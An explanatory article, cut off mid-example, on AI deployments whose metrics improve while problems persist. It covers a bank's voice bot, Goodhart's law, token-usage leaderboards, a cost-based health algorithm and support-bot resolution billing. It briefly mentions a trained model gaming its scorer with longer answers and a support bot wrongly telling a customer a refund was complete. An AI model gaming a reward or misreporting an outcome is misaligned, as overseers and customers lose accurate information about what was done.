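# Illusory solutions in AI deployment: how a system can look successful while the problem remains

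## What is an illusory solution?

An illusory solution is an AI deployment whose reported measures improve while the underlying problem does not. A deployment here means an AI system used in an organisation, such as a chatbot that answers a bank's customers or a coding assistant in a software team. Managers seldom see the underlying problem directly. They see counts of calls, tickets and hours, which can improve for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone was helped. Organisations also make the opposite mistake, dismissing a deployment as a failure when it does some good that their counts don't measure.

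### The Commonwealth Bank voice bot

In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot worked out what each caller wanted and passed them to a specialist where necessary. It also handled identity checks and balance enquiries, and had reportedly cut calls by 2,000 a week, as MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable* relayed from the Australian Financial Review. In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* links 45 of them to the bot.

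The staff answering the phones gave a different account. Their union, the Finance Sector Union, said in *WIN*, a notice to members, that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime and had told team leaders to pick up calls. The union took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. By 21 August, after a three-week review, the bank had agreed to keep the 45 roles, Crozier (2025) reported in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bank apologised to the staff and called its assessment an "error" that "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". At the annual meeting that October, its chairman told a former employee, "We made a mistake," according to Rose in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*.

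That public statement does not mention calls. The union says management admitted that it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would go on for months. Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites the Australian Financial Review in reporting that the bank had to concede that calls had risen.

The call records are not public, and it is unclear what the 2,000 counts. MPA describes a fall in call volumes. American Banker reports that the bank claimed fewer calls *for human workers*, which is a different quantity, since a bot can take calls away from staff while the total goes up. Information Age's *CBA replaces 90 support staff with AI chatbot* describes calls "diverted" from the contact centres, and The Market Online gives the 2,000 as a reduction that the bank expected, so it may have been a forecast. In *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs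 agenda in Fair Work*, the Finance Sector Union complained that the bank had produced no evidence for the number and would not explain how it had chosen the roles. The union later wrote in *CBA's AI debacle a case study in what not to do* that the claim had failed against evidence in the tribunal dispute, but it did not publish that evidence.

No one outside the bank knows why calls rose, either. In *An industry at risk*, McPherson, the union's assistant national secretary, says the bot directed callers badly, so they had to ring back repeatedly. If so, the bot was creating some of the work it appeared to remove. The explanation is plausible, but McPherson gives no figures, and both the union and the bank have a stake in the answer.

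Press accounts may also have confused two systems. Rose reports that one of the 45, Kathryn Sullivan, had spent years teaching a chatbot named Bumblebee how to respond to customers, and ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* names Bumblebee as the bot behind the cuts. But according to the union's article, Sullivan worked on scripts for a text messaging system, not a phone line.

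Microsoft, which has since built a new customer service platform with the bank, says the contact centre receives 50,000 phone calls a day. That is 250,000 to 350,000 a week, depending on weekend volume, so 2,000 calls is 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of the total. CX Foundation (2026) gives the centre more than 2,400 agents in 2025, and MPA gives about 3,000 workers. The same share of that workforce is roughly 14 to 24 people, while the bank declared 45 redundant. Even if the 2,000 figure is accurate, it therefore accounts for about half of the cut at most. This estimate is crude, because the bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on by doing the identity check first, and because the 45 worked in one unit with its own mix of calls.

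### From activity to outcome

The *outcome* of a deployment is the state of the world that the organisation wants to change. If a customer rings about a missing refund, the outcome is whether the money arrives. Outcomes are often slow or expensive to observe, so organisations track a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome. There are four stages between switching on a tool and getting the outcome, and a deployment can do well at any of them and badly at the next.

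| Stage | Voice bot | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Activity: people use the tool | Callers talk to the bot | Developers accept its suggestions |
| Output: the tool produces something | An identity check, a balance, a transfer | Code |
| Proxy: a reported number moves | 2,000 fewer calls a week | More tickets closed |
| Outcome: the problem shrinks | Callers get what they rang for, with less work for staff | The software does what its users need |

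People can use a bot heavily even when its answers are useless. Good answers may not reduce the number of calls if most callers had a harder question. The number of calls that reach staff can fall because callers got their answer or because they hung up, and that day's call count would be the same either way.

The bank inferred from fewer calls that there was less work, and from less work that it did not need 45 people. Its mistake was in moving from the proxy to the outcome. Overtime and team leaders answering phones are much more direct evidence of the outcome, because they show that the unit was short of labour. A unit that pays for overtime month after month does not have 45 people to spare, whatever the bot's log contains. The union could therefore win the argument about jobs without disproving the 2,000 figure, and it is quite possible that nobody has disproved it.

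*Metric substitution* means managing by a proxy as if it were the outcome. It is closely related to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Using a proxy is not in itself a mistake, since a contact centre of this size cannot interview every caller, and some proxies are much better than others. Commonwealth Bank (2024) said that AI-powered messaging in its app had helped to cut call centre waiting times by 40 per cent over a financial year. Customers experience waiting directly, so this measure is close to the outcome, although "helped" does not specify how much of the fall was due to the AI.

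According to CommBank's account in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026), about 84.6 per cent of customers' self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 ended in a resolution within the messaging channel. Neither Tarre nor Microsoft explains how the bank decides that a conversation counts as resolved, and what the figure means depends on that.

### The parts of a deployment

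People say that "the AI" worked or failed, but a deployment has several parts. Microsoft's description of the bank's new platform is detailed enough to show them. (Whether the 2025 voice bot had any connection with this platform is unclear.)

The *AI component* is the model, as distinct from the software, rules, data and people around it. On the bank's platform, a model interprets what a customer wants and routes the conversation. Simple questions go to a conversational bot. Questions about the bank's public information go to a system that looks up relevant material and has a model write an answer from it (retrieval-augmented generation). Fraud disputes follow a fixed sequence of steps because they are regulated, and sensitive conversations go to a human specialist. Much of the customer's experience therefore depends on things other than the model.

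A *wrapper* is a product that adds prompts, an interface or data access to a model that someone else built. The bank's text chatbot is roughly a wrapper. The bank moved nearly 700 existing chatbot topics into Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building such bots, and launched the result in November 2024. *Integration* is the connection of a model to an organisation's existing software and routines. When the platform hands a customer to a specialist, it is supposed to pass on the whole context of the conversation. If that connection fails, the customer has to start again, however well the model understood the request.

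An *agent pipeline* is a chain of model calls and software actions that carries out a task with little human input. A refund pipeline might read the complaint, find the payment, check it against the rules, send the money and close the case. The bank's routing is a small step toward such a pipeline, and Microsoft lists multi-agent workflows among the planned extensions.

McPherson's complaint about badly directed calls shows why the vocabulary matters. The model may have misunderstood the caller's request and chosen the wrong queue. It may have understood the request, but an outdated routing rule sent the call to the wrong queue. Or the call may have reached the right specialist, who had no record of what the caller had already said. In each case the customer calls again and the call count goes up by one, but replacing the model would help only with the misunderstanding.

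### The two conditions

A deployment is an illusory solution when two things are true together:

1. The reported measure improves.
2. The outcome does not improve relative to the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened over the same period without the AI.

The bank's case depends on the comparison in the second condition, which is easy to skip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that calls reaching staff rose by 3,000 a week after the launch. If they would have risen by 5,000 without the bot, then the bot removed 2,000 calls a week. The bank's number was right, and so were the workers who said that the phones were getting busier. Now suppose that calls would have stayed level without the bot. Then the bot added 3,000 calls a week, because misdirected customers rang back, while its own log showed 2,000 handled. Staff answering the phones would see the same increase in both cases. Telling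 the cases apart requires an estimate of how many calls staff would have received without the bot, for example from a group of callers who bypass it.

The bank admits that its staffing decision was wrong, and it was. It is unclear whether the bot reduced the work at all, and this will probably remain unclear unless the call records are released. The popular account that the bot simply failed goes further than the evidence.

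The same reasoning applies when outcomes are improving. If waiting times fall by a tenth in a quarter but would have fallen as much without the bot, and the bot gets the credit, it meets both conditions even though customers are waiting less.

The two conditions also distinguish an illusory solution from a visible failure, in which the reported measure gets worse along with the outcome. If the bank's own figures had shown calls rising in the first weeks, it would have had no grounds for declaring anyone redundant because of the bot. Visible failures can be expensive, but people tend to repair them, whereas they rely on an illusory solution when making further decisions, as the bank did when it decided on redundancies.

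Deliberate fraud requires somebody who knows that the claim is false. The union reported that its members considered the bank's claim "an outright lie", the bank called it an error, and the public evidence does not settle which it was. An illusory solution can arise even when everyone is honest. A bot can log its calls correctly, an analyst can add them up correctly, and a manager can report the total in good faith, all without anyone checking whether the callers rang again an hour later. Fraud and illusory solutions also need different remedies, because an auditor who compares the report with the log will catch an invented number but will pass an accurate count of the wrong thing.

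A real benefit that arrives late is harder to distinguish from an illusory solution. Staff need time to learn a new system, engineers fix its worst routing errors, and customers get used to it. The bot went live in June and the bank announced the cuts in July, so the decision rested on at most two months of operation. That was too short to show whether the bot would produce a lasting fall in calls. McPherson reports that the bank agreed to pause the rollout, so the bot may not have had the chance to produce one. Somebody therefore has to set a date beforehand for judging a deployment, or its supporters can defend it indefinitely by saying that the benefits are still coming.

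### Which problem?

A deployment can solve one problem and leave another untouched, or make it worse. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, claimed that its AI could do the work of around 700 customer service agents. ITPro reports that Klarna's chief executive later planned to bring in more human agents, with AI as the basic form of support and people as a premium option. One might expect this if the AI was good at lowering costs but less good at the service some customers wanted, although ITPro's account contains no measurement of either. Klarna's finance department would judge the AI differently from a customer with a complicated dispute.

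Commonwealth Bank's bot may have been meant to solve at least three problems. A spokesperson quoted by iTnews mentioned making help easier and faster for customers and freeing staff for complex queries. The redundancies imply a third aim, reducing the wage bill. Rising calls and overtime are strong evidence that the bot did not save wages and fairly strong evidence that it did not free staff. They are only indirect evidence about whether it helped customers, because someone who got a balance from the bot in thirty seconds was well served even in a week when the phones were overloaded.

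Whether the bot succeeded depends on which of these problems it was meant to solve. The bank has to decide that before anyone looks at the numbers, because afterwards someone can always find a problem that fits the available number. The choice also determines what to measure. If the bank had written down in June that the bot was meant to reduce the hours its staff spent on calls, it would have been obvious to check the overtime sheets in July.

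## How does a metric take the place of the problem?

A team that has defined the right problem still has to pick a number to watch, and once people try to improve that number, it can stop reflecting the problem. The economist Charles Goodhart described this in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The more familiar wording, about measures that become targets, came later.

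Neither wording explains the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest, and nobody has to do anything wrong for it to happen. Write M for the proxy, G for the outcome and ε for the error between them:

$$M = G + \varepsilon$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pilots 20 AI tools and surveys users on how many hours a week each one saves. The true savings average 2 hours with a standard deviation of 1, and the survey adds random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. A tool can top the list because it is good or because its survey happened to come out high, and usually it is some of both. If G and ε are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, the expected true saving of a tool that scores m is

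$$E[G \mid M=m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(m-\mu)$$

where μ is the average true saving and the σ² terms are the variances of outcome and error. Here the fraction is one half, so half of the winner's lead over the average is error. The best of 20 tools will typically score about 4.6 hours and save about 3.3.

The company has still chosen well, since 3.3 hours is better than 2. But anyone who promised the board 4.6 will have to explain what looks like a drop, even though none took place. The company can avoid this by shrinking the winning score toward the average beforehand, or by surveying the winner again. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this problem as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat.

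*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds that the effect is very weak when the errors are normally distributed. But if enormous errors are much more common than enormous outcomes (formally, if the error has a power-law tail thicker than the outcome's), then M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M. Picking the very highest score is then worse than picking one that is just high.

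In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone checked it. For example, readers of an AI tool's meeting summaries might prefer shorter ones in tests with lengths from 200 to 1,000 words. Engineers might then tune the tool for brevity until it produces a single sentence that leaves out what the meeting decided. The failure is hard to predict because the first rounds of tuning do improve the summaries.

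*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy and an outcome rise together, but raising the proxy doesn't improve the outcome. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a system trained to get high scores from an automatic scorer may learn to write longer answers that are no better. The same thing can happen when a manager notices that the most productive engineers use AI the most and tells everyone else to use it as much. If those engineers would have been the most productive anyway, usage will rise without increasing output.

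In the *adversarial* variant, other people react to the metric in pursuit of their own goals. The standard example, possibly apocryphal, is that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. The equivalent in an AI deployment is an employee who gives the AI pointless work because they are ranked by how much they use it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional case does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. This seems right as history, because random error is present before anyone applies pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original discussion. The distinctions are still useful to a manager, because a bigger survey reduces random error but does not stop staff from inflating the count.

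### Tokenmaxxing at Meta, Amazon and Uber

In the first half of 2026, several large technology companies pressed their staff to use more AI, and some employees began competing to use the most tokens, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and OpenAI estimates that each is about four characters long.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard of token use called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) relays The Information's report that the leaderboard covered more than 85,000 staff, displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total use over 30 days exceeded 60 trillion tokens. The top user averaged 281 billion, which Munis estimates could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The average across all staff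 is about 700 million, so if both figures cover the same 30 days, the top user consumed around 400 times the average. In a distribution with this kind of thick tail, the highest scores are the least meaningful. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers.

The leaderboard closed two days after the press report. Its closing notice described it as "a fun way for people to look at tokens" and said it was closing because its data had leaked. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down voluntarily, not at the company's request. The competition was unofficial, but staff had reason to take it seriously. Meta's head of personnel had told them the year before that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and the company kept a separate official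 dashboard of engineers' token use.

Amazon had a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. In May the Financial Times article *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported that some employees were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents, to generate needless activity. Amazon had told staff that token statistics would not count in performance evaluations, but several did not believe it, and one told the newspaper, "Managers are looking at it". Amazon said in a statement that MeshClaw let thousands of employees automate repetitive tasks every day. Both accounts can be true, and nobody has published an estimate of the share of tokens wasted.

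Amazon closed one leaderboard, KiroRank, on 29 May, and accounts of the reason differ. The internal announcement said that it had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI, according to 404 Media, while employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Some admitted to cheating, one of them after management had complained that they were not using AI enough. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* relays a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that the ranking had begun with "good intentions" but had led employees to inflate their consumption at Amazon's expense. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he said. Amazon said publicly that a group of employees had built KiroRank and that the company had never approved it. Lichtenberg's *'We may be flying blind'* (2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune it tracks tokens to understand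 cost and efficiency and discourages using them to measure developers' productivity.

The employees interviewed were anonymous and may not be typical. But Treadwell had no motive to invent the inflation, and the remark is the best evidence that it was large enough to matter.

Uber's trouble was mainly financial. It ranked software engineers by their use of AI tools and spent its entire AI budget for 2026 in about four months. When asked in May about the connection between usage and product, its president, Andrew Macdonald, replied, "That link is not there yet" (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). He added that Uber might be shipping more, but that it was very hard to connect the usage statistics to, say, 25 per cent more useful features for consumers. According to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026),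 Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool, so somebody who uses two can spend $3,000.

The overrun is weaker evidence of waste than it seems. Willison (2026), a software developer, points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. A company can exceed a budget based on a bad forecast even if it uses every token well. Macdonald's remark is more revealing because it is an admission that Uber could not tell whether the tokens were well spent.

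In August Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, announced that four times as many employees were using frontier AI tools and that the cost per token had fallen. This replaces one proxy with another. Cost per token can fall while the total bill rises, and Naga did not disclose whether Uber was using more or less computing overall. Rogelberg cites a brief by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450 per cent. This implies that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level.

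### The case for usage targets

The targets had a sensible purpose, because people with a working routine rarely experiment with a new tool unprompted, and they cannot find out what it is good for without experimenting. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, makes this argument in Roytburg (2026), *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, but he also warns that people told to use more of a resource will do so. In Rogelberg (2026), *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*, Scott Wu, whose company Cognition sells a coding agent, calls the practice "directionally correct" but says that companies should rank engineers by output if they rank them by a number at all.

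Stronger claims came from people with more at stake. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that its best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". That may be true, but it is easy to conclude from it that spending more on tokens makes engineers more productive. An engineer who was already the best at Meta is a poor guide to what the same tokens would do for the others.

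If the aim is to get people to try a tool, a usage target is reasonable for the first few months, because the number who have tried it is very close to the outcome. The form of the target also matters. An unwilling developer can meet a weekly-use target like Amazon's with one trivial prompt, which wastes almost nothing, but a ranking by tokens has no ceiling, so employees always have a reason to use more. Most of the waste that employees described came from rankings, and a company could drop those while still pushing employees to experiment.

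### Substitution without gaming

In the best-documented case of a proxy replacing the problem without anyone gaming it, American health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The algorithm, from the 2010s, was a conventional prediction model far simpler than current AI systems. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained its inputs, its scores and the patients' later records from a large academic hospital. Their main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

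The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients were also sicker at equal scores on blood pressure, blood sugar and other laboratory measures.

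The algorithm's developers had trained it, without using race, to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year, and it did this well for both Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of predicted risk, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But cost depends on whether sick people get treatment as well as on how sick they are. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how sick they were. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

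The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the quantity each model predicted. The table shows what each model's top 3 per cent of patients accounted for.

| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
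| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target, and the differences in accuracy are modest. But the measure of the group's composition, which nobody was optimising, nearly doubles across the models. A developer who compared the models only on how well they predicted cost would have picked the first and had no reason to suspect a problem.

In the equation M = G + ε, the error ε ran in one direction for one group of patients, so it did not average out as random noise would. Collecting more of the same data would have made the algorithm's predictions more certain but no fairer. Human review helped only a little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores.

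The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell from 48,772 to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

The number of recorded conditions is itself a proxy for need, because patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients saw doctors less, the true gap was probably larger than the measured one. The study also did not compare the programme with a hospital that had no algorithm, so it shows that a metric replaced the problem, but not that the deployment as a whole was an illusory solution. Predicting cost was a defensible choice for saving money, which was one of the programmes' aims.

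### Active users, code share and hours saved

Most organisations that report on AI today use more ordinary measures than a token ranking, the simplest being the number of active users. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) explains that in Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard, which tracks use of its workplace assistant, an active user is someone who has taken at least one intentional action in the past 28 days. Someone who asked for a single email draft three weeks ago therefore counts the same as someone whose job has changed completely. Young cites monitoring data from the analytics firm ActivTrak in which 57 per cent of AI users spent under 1 per cent of their working hours in AI tools, or less than 24 minutes of a 40-hour week.

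That statistic can instead understate a tool's value. An employee who spends two minutes giving an agent a task and collects the finished work an hour later may have gained a lot from very little time in the tool. Time in the tool was a fair measure of how deeply people used AI when they used chatbots, but it is a worse one now that they delegate to agents.

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure whether anybody needed the code, though it looks closer to real work. At Uber, agents generated around 10 per cent of the code and 95 per cent of engineers used AI coding tools, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*. The share also depends on how long the code is. Suppose a team's engineers write 900 lines in a week and its AI writes 100, a share of 10 per cent. If the engineers write as much the following week, but the AI solves the same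 task in 900 wordier lines, its share rises to 50 per cent without the software doing anything new.

The AI share of code doesn't measure reliability either. Fortune (2026) reported in March on internal Amazon documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell told staff that the shopping site's availability had not been good recently, after a string of outages in the most severe category. Amazon called the meeting about the outages routine and denied having introduced new approval rules for engineers who work with AI. Whatever caused the outages, a line of AI-written code that brings the site down counts as much toward the AI share as a line that works.

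A high share of AI-written code can still come with a real gain. If AI writes most of a team's code, and the team ships as much as before with the same fault rate and fewer hours of work, those three results show that the gain is real.

Hours saved by AI benefit an employer only if employees fill the time with something useful. Some figures for hours saved come from surveys, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Boston Consulting Group surveyed nearly 12,000 frontline employees in 2026, and Rogelberg reports that 42 per cent said regular AI use saved them about eight hours a week. Half of the respondents said they were not spending the saved time on other strategic projects, and 66 per cent had received little or no guidance on how to use it. Some may have gone home earlier, which benefits them but will not appear in the company's results.

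Other figures for hours saved come from a formula. Microsoft's dashboard reports "assisted hours", a modelled estimate. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate index, which multiplies an employee's token count by factors for frequency, recency, seniority, task difficulty and autonomy. The framework then uses recent activity to estimate hours saved. The index discounts near-identical prompts, so repeating one large request adds little to the score, but this would not stop an employee from having an agent invent a hundred different pointless tasks. The seniority factor is odder still, since in the illustrative settings a chief executive's tokens count seven times as much as an ordinary employee's, whatever the executive does with them.

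Rajah and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot replace a causal study of productivity and ultimately needs to be validated against real outcomes. A manager who sees only "hours saved" on a slide may not know that the figure is a usage count converted into hours, and that no one has observed any hours being saved.

### Testing a proxy

Before relying on a proxy, a team can ask whether it moves when the outcome moves, whether it can rise without the outcome improving, and who can change it.

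| Proxy | Change in the outcome that it misses | How it rises alone | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | A developer solves the problem with less AI | Agents run needless tasks | Any user |
| Active users | People go from trivial to serious use | One prompt a month | Any user, and whoever defines "active" |
| AI share of code | The same amount of code has fewer faults | The AI writes longer code | Developers, and whoever sets the counting rule |
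| Self-reported hours saved | The quality of the work improves | Respondents guess generously | Respondents |
| Medical cost, as a stand-in for need | A patient falls ill and gets no treatment | Treatment becomes more expensive | Hospitals and insurers |

To find out whether a proxy moves with the outcome, the team needs past cases in which it knows both. The hospital had laboratory results, but nobody had compared them with the scores. The team also needs to check the correlation within subgroups, because a high overall correlation can hide a failure. Cost and illness were highly correlated across all patients, and the researchers found the failure only when they split the patients by race. For a support bot, the split might be between simple and complicated requests, and for a coding assistant, between new and old software.

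The quickest way to test whether a proxy can rise while the problem remains is to have someone spend an afternoon raising it as far as possible without helping a single customer. The team then looks at how far it rose. Amazon employees did this with token counts, at some expense. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* quotes one who described maximising the throughput as "the most fun I've had at work". A proxy that passes this test may still fail after a year of good-faith optimisation, because the extremal and causal variants of Goodhart's law can occur even when nobody is trying to game the metric.

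The list of people who can change a proxy should include those who define it as well as those it measures. A vendor that decides when a support case counts as "resolved" can improve the figure by changing its settings. The question is whether anyone on the list gains when the number goes up. Patients played no part in producing the cost figures that determined their scores, and nobody was gaming those figures, so that proxy looks safe on this question but fails badly on the first one.

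Amazon replaced the token count with "normalised deployments", which heise describes as measuring how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This metric is harder to inflate than the token count, because an agent can use tokens all night without deploying anything. A developer could still raise it by splitting one change into three deployments, unless the normalisation corrects for that. It also doesn't measure whether customers wanted the change, so Amazon would still have to check it against something customers notice, such as how often the site goes down.

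## When a support bot reports a case resolved, is the customer's problem solved?

Some customer service vendors now charge by the number of cases their bots resolve, so how a vendor defines "resolved" affects what its clients pay. A cruder measure is *containment*, the share of support conversations that end without reaching a human employee. A company can raise containment by hiding the button for reaching a person. A resolution should mean that the customer got what they came for, but whether it does depends on how the vendor counts.

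### How Intercom and Zendesk count

Intercom sells customer service software with an AI agent called Fin and charges $0.99 for each case Fin resolves. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's billing guide, describes two ways for a case to qualify. In a *confirmed resolution*, the customer answers Fin with something like "Ok thanks". In an *assumed resolution*, the customer receives an answer and leaves without asking for more help. According to Fin's pricing page, a case can qualify this way after 24 hours without a reply from the customer.

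Intercom does not count every silence as a resolution. It records none if Fin only returned a greeting, or asked a question that the customer never answered. If a customer comes back to the same conversation, Intercom removes the charge, even in a later billing period. But Sher confirms that it charges for a customer who leaves frustrated after an answer, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a human. It also charges when an employee steps in after Fin has answered, if the customer had not asked for more help. In May 2025 Intercom announced at a product event that it would not charge in such cases, then withdrew the announcement, which its staff called a "misstep" in a user forum thread started by bosbeest (2025), *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*.

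Zendesk, a competitor, introduced a stricter test on 18 May 2026. As Zendesk describes it, after 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the bot satisfied the request. If the model confirms this, the case is a "verified resolution" and Zendesk bills for it. If not, the case is a "contained resolution" and Zendesk doesn't charge for it.

| Term | What the customer did | Further check | Billed |
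|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed resolution (Intercom) | Replied that the answer helped | None | Yes |
| Assumed resolution (Intercom) | Left after an answer and stayed silent for 24 hours | None | Yes |
| Contained resolution (Zendesk) | Stayed silent for 72 hours | A language model did not confirm success | No |
| Verified resolution (Zendesk) | Stayed silent for 72 hours | A language model confirmed success | Yes |

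Zendesk counts more conversations as resolved on its dashboard than on its bill. Until May, the dashboard's "automated resolution rate" included only verified cases. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the rate now includes contained cases too, and warns customers that theirs may rise. If a company has 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are verified and 150 contained, its rate goes from 40 to 55 per cent. The additional 15 points all come from conversations that a language model checked and did not find that the problem was solved. Zendesk shows the two kinds separately and has recalculated up to two years of history, so its own charts should be consistent. But a manager who compares this year's chart with last year's slides will see an increase caused by the change in definition.

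A few weeks later, Intercom changed the denominator of Fin's resolution rate. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives the example of a company with 1,000 conversations. Fin is active in 750 of them, gets the chance to answer in 500 and resolves 250. The change raises the resolution rate from 33 per cent (250 out of 750) to 50 per cent (250 out of 500). The new rate is arguably a better measure of the bot, since it excludes questions that Fin was configured to pass on. But the company wanted fewer conversations for its staff, and the relevant figure for that is what Intercom calls the automation rate, which stayed at 250 out of 1,000.

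"Deflection" is even looser. In Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, it includes customers who left before getting any answer or after reacting negatively to one.

### What silence and transcripts leave out

Many people who get a good answer close the window without thanking the bot, so silence doesn't necessarily mean failure. But a silent customer may also have given up, phoned instead, or started a new chat in the hope of a better answer. Others don't yet know whether their problem is solved. A customer who has been told that a refund takes five working days has no reason to complain within 24 or even 72 hours.

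A language model that reads the transcript catches some of these cases, such as when the bot answered a different question from the one the customer asked, but it cannot establish what happened outside the conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a chat from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in which a customer had paid 653 but was refunded only 598. The bot replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. The customer persisted, and a human worker found a service fee that was still owed and refunded it. If the customer had left after the bot's reply, a careful reader of the transcript might have noticed that the missing 55 was unexplained, but would have needed the payment record to tell whether the company still owed it.

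The gap between reported and actual resolution widens when the bot can take actions itself. A contributor to evidueMaker's forum thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) points out that a customer can leave happy after reading "your refund is on its way" even if the payment system never received the instruction.

### Paying per resolution

A vendor that charges per seat or per message earns as much from useless answers as from good ones. Charging per resolution gives the vendor a reason to improve the bot, and Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* (2026) credits this pricing with tying what customers pay to business outcomes. Zendesk warns in its marketing that a bot without true resolution amounts to "scaling false success".

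The vendor defines what counts as a resolution, collects the data and bills the buyer. Intercom earns $0.99 if an annoyed customer leaves, but nothing if that customer asks for a person. The buyer controls many of the settings that determine how easily customers reach a person, but saves staff time when they don't, so neither the vendor nor the buyer has an immediate reason to object. Zendesk's verification reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because Zendesk is paid only for cases that pass its own checks. Info-Tech Research Group calls the verified-resolution claim "unverifiable" without something like Quality Score, a forthcoming Zendesk tool that would assess every interaction.

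Buyers can at least inspect the cases. Sher explains how to list every conversation Intercom billed, and Zendesk (2026) has added a table of the tickets it counts. In another thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), a contributor suggests exporting a month of conversations and counting those in which an employee replied after Fin's last answer. The contributor estimates that this takes about 15 minutes. It finds the cases in which the company paid for a resolution by Fin but staff finished the job.

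### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bot handles 10,000 conversations in a month and its dashboard shows a resolution rate of 67 per cent.

| Group | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Counted as resolved | 6,700 |
| Confirmed by the customer | 2,000 |
| Assumed from silence | 4,700 |
| Silent, then returned with the same issue | 1,175 |
| Silent, and gave up | 470 |
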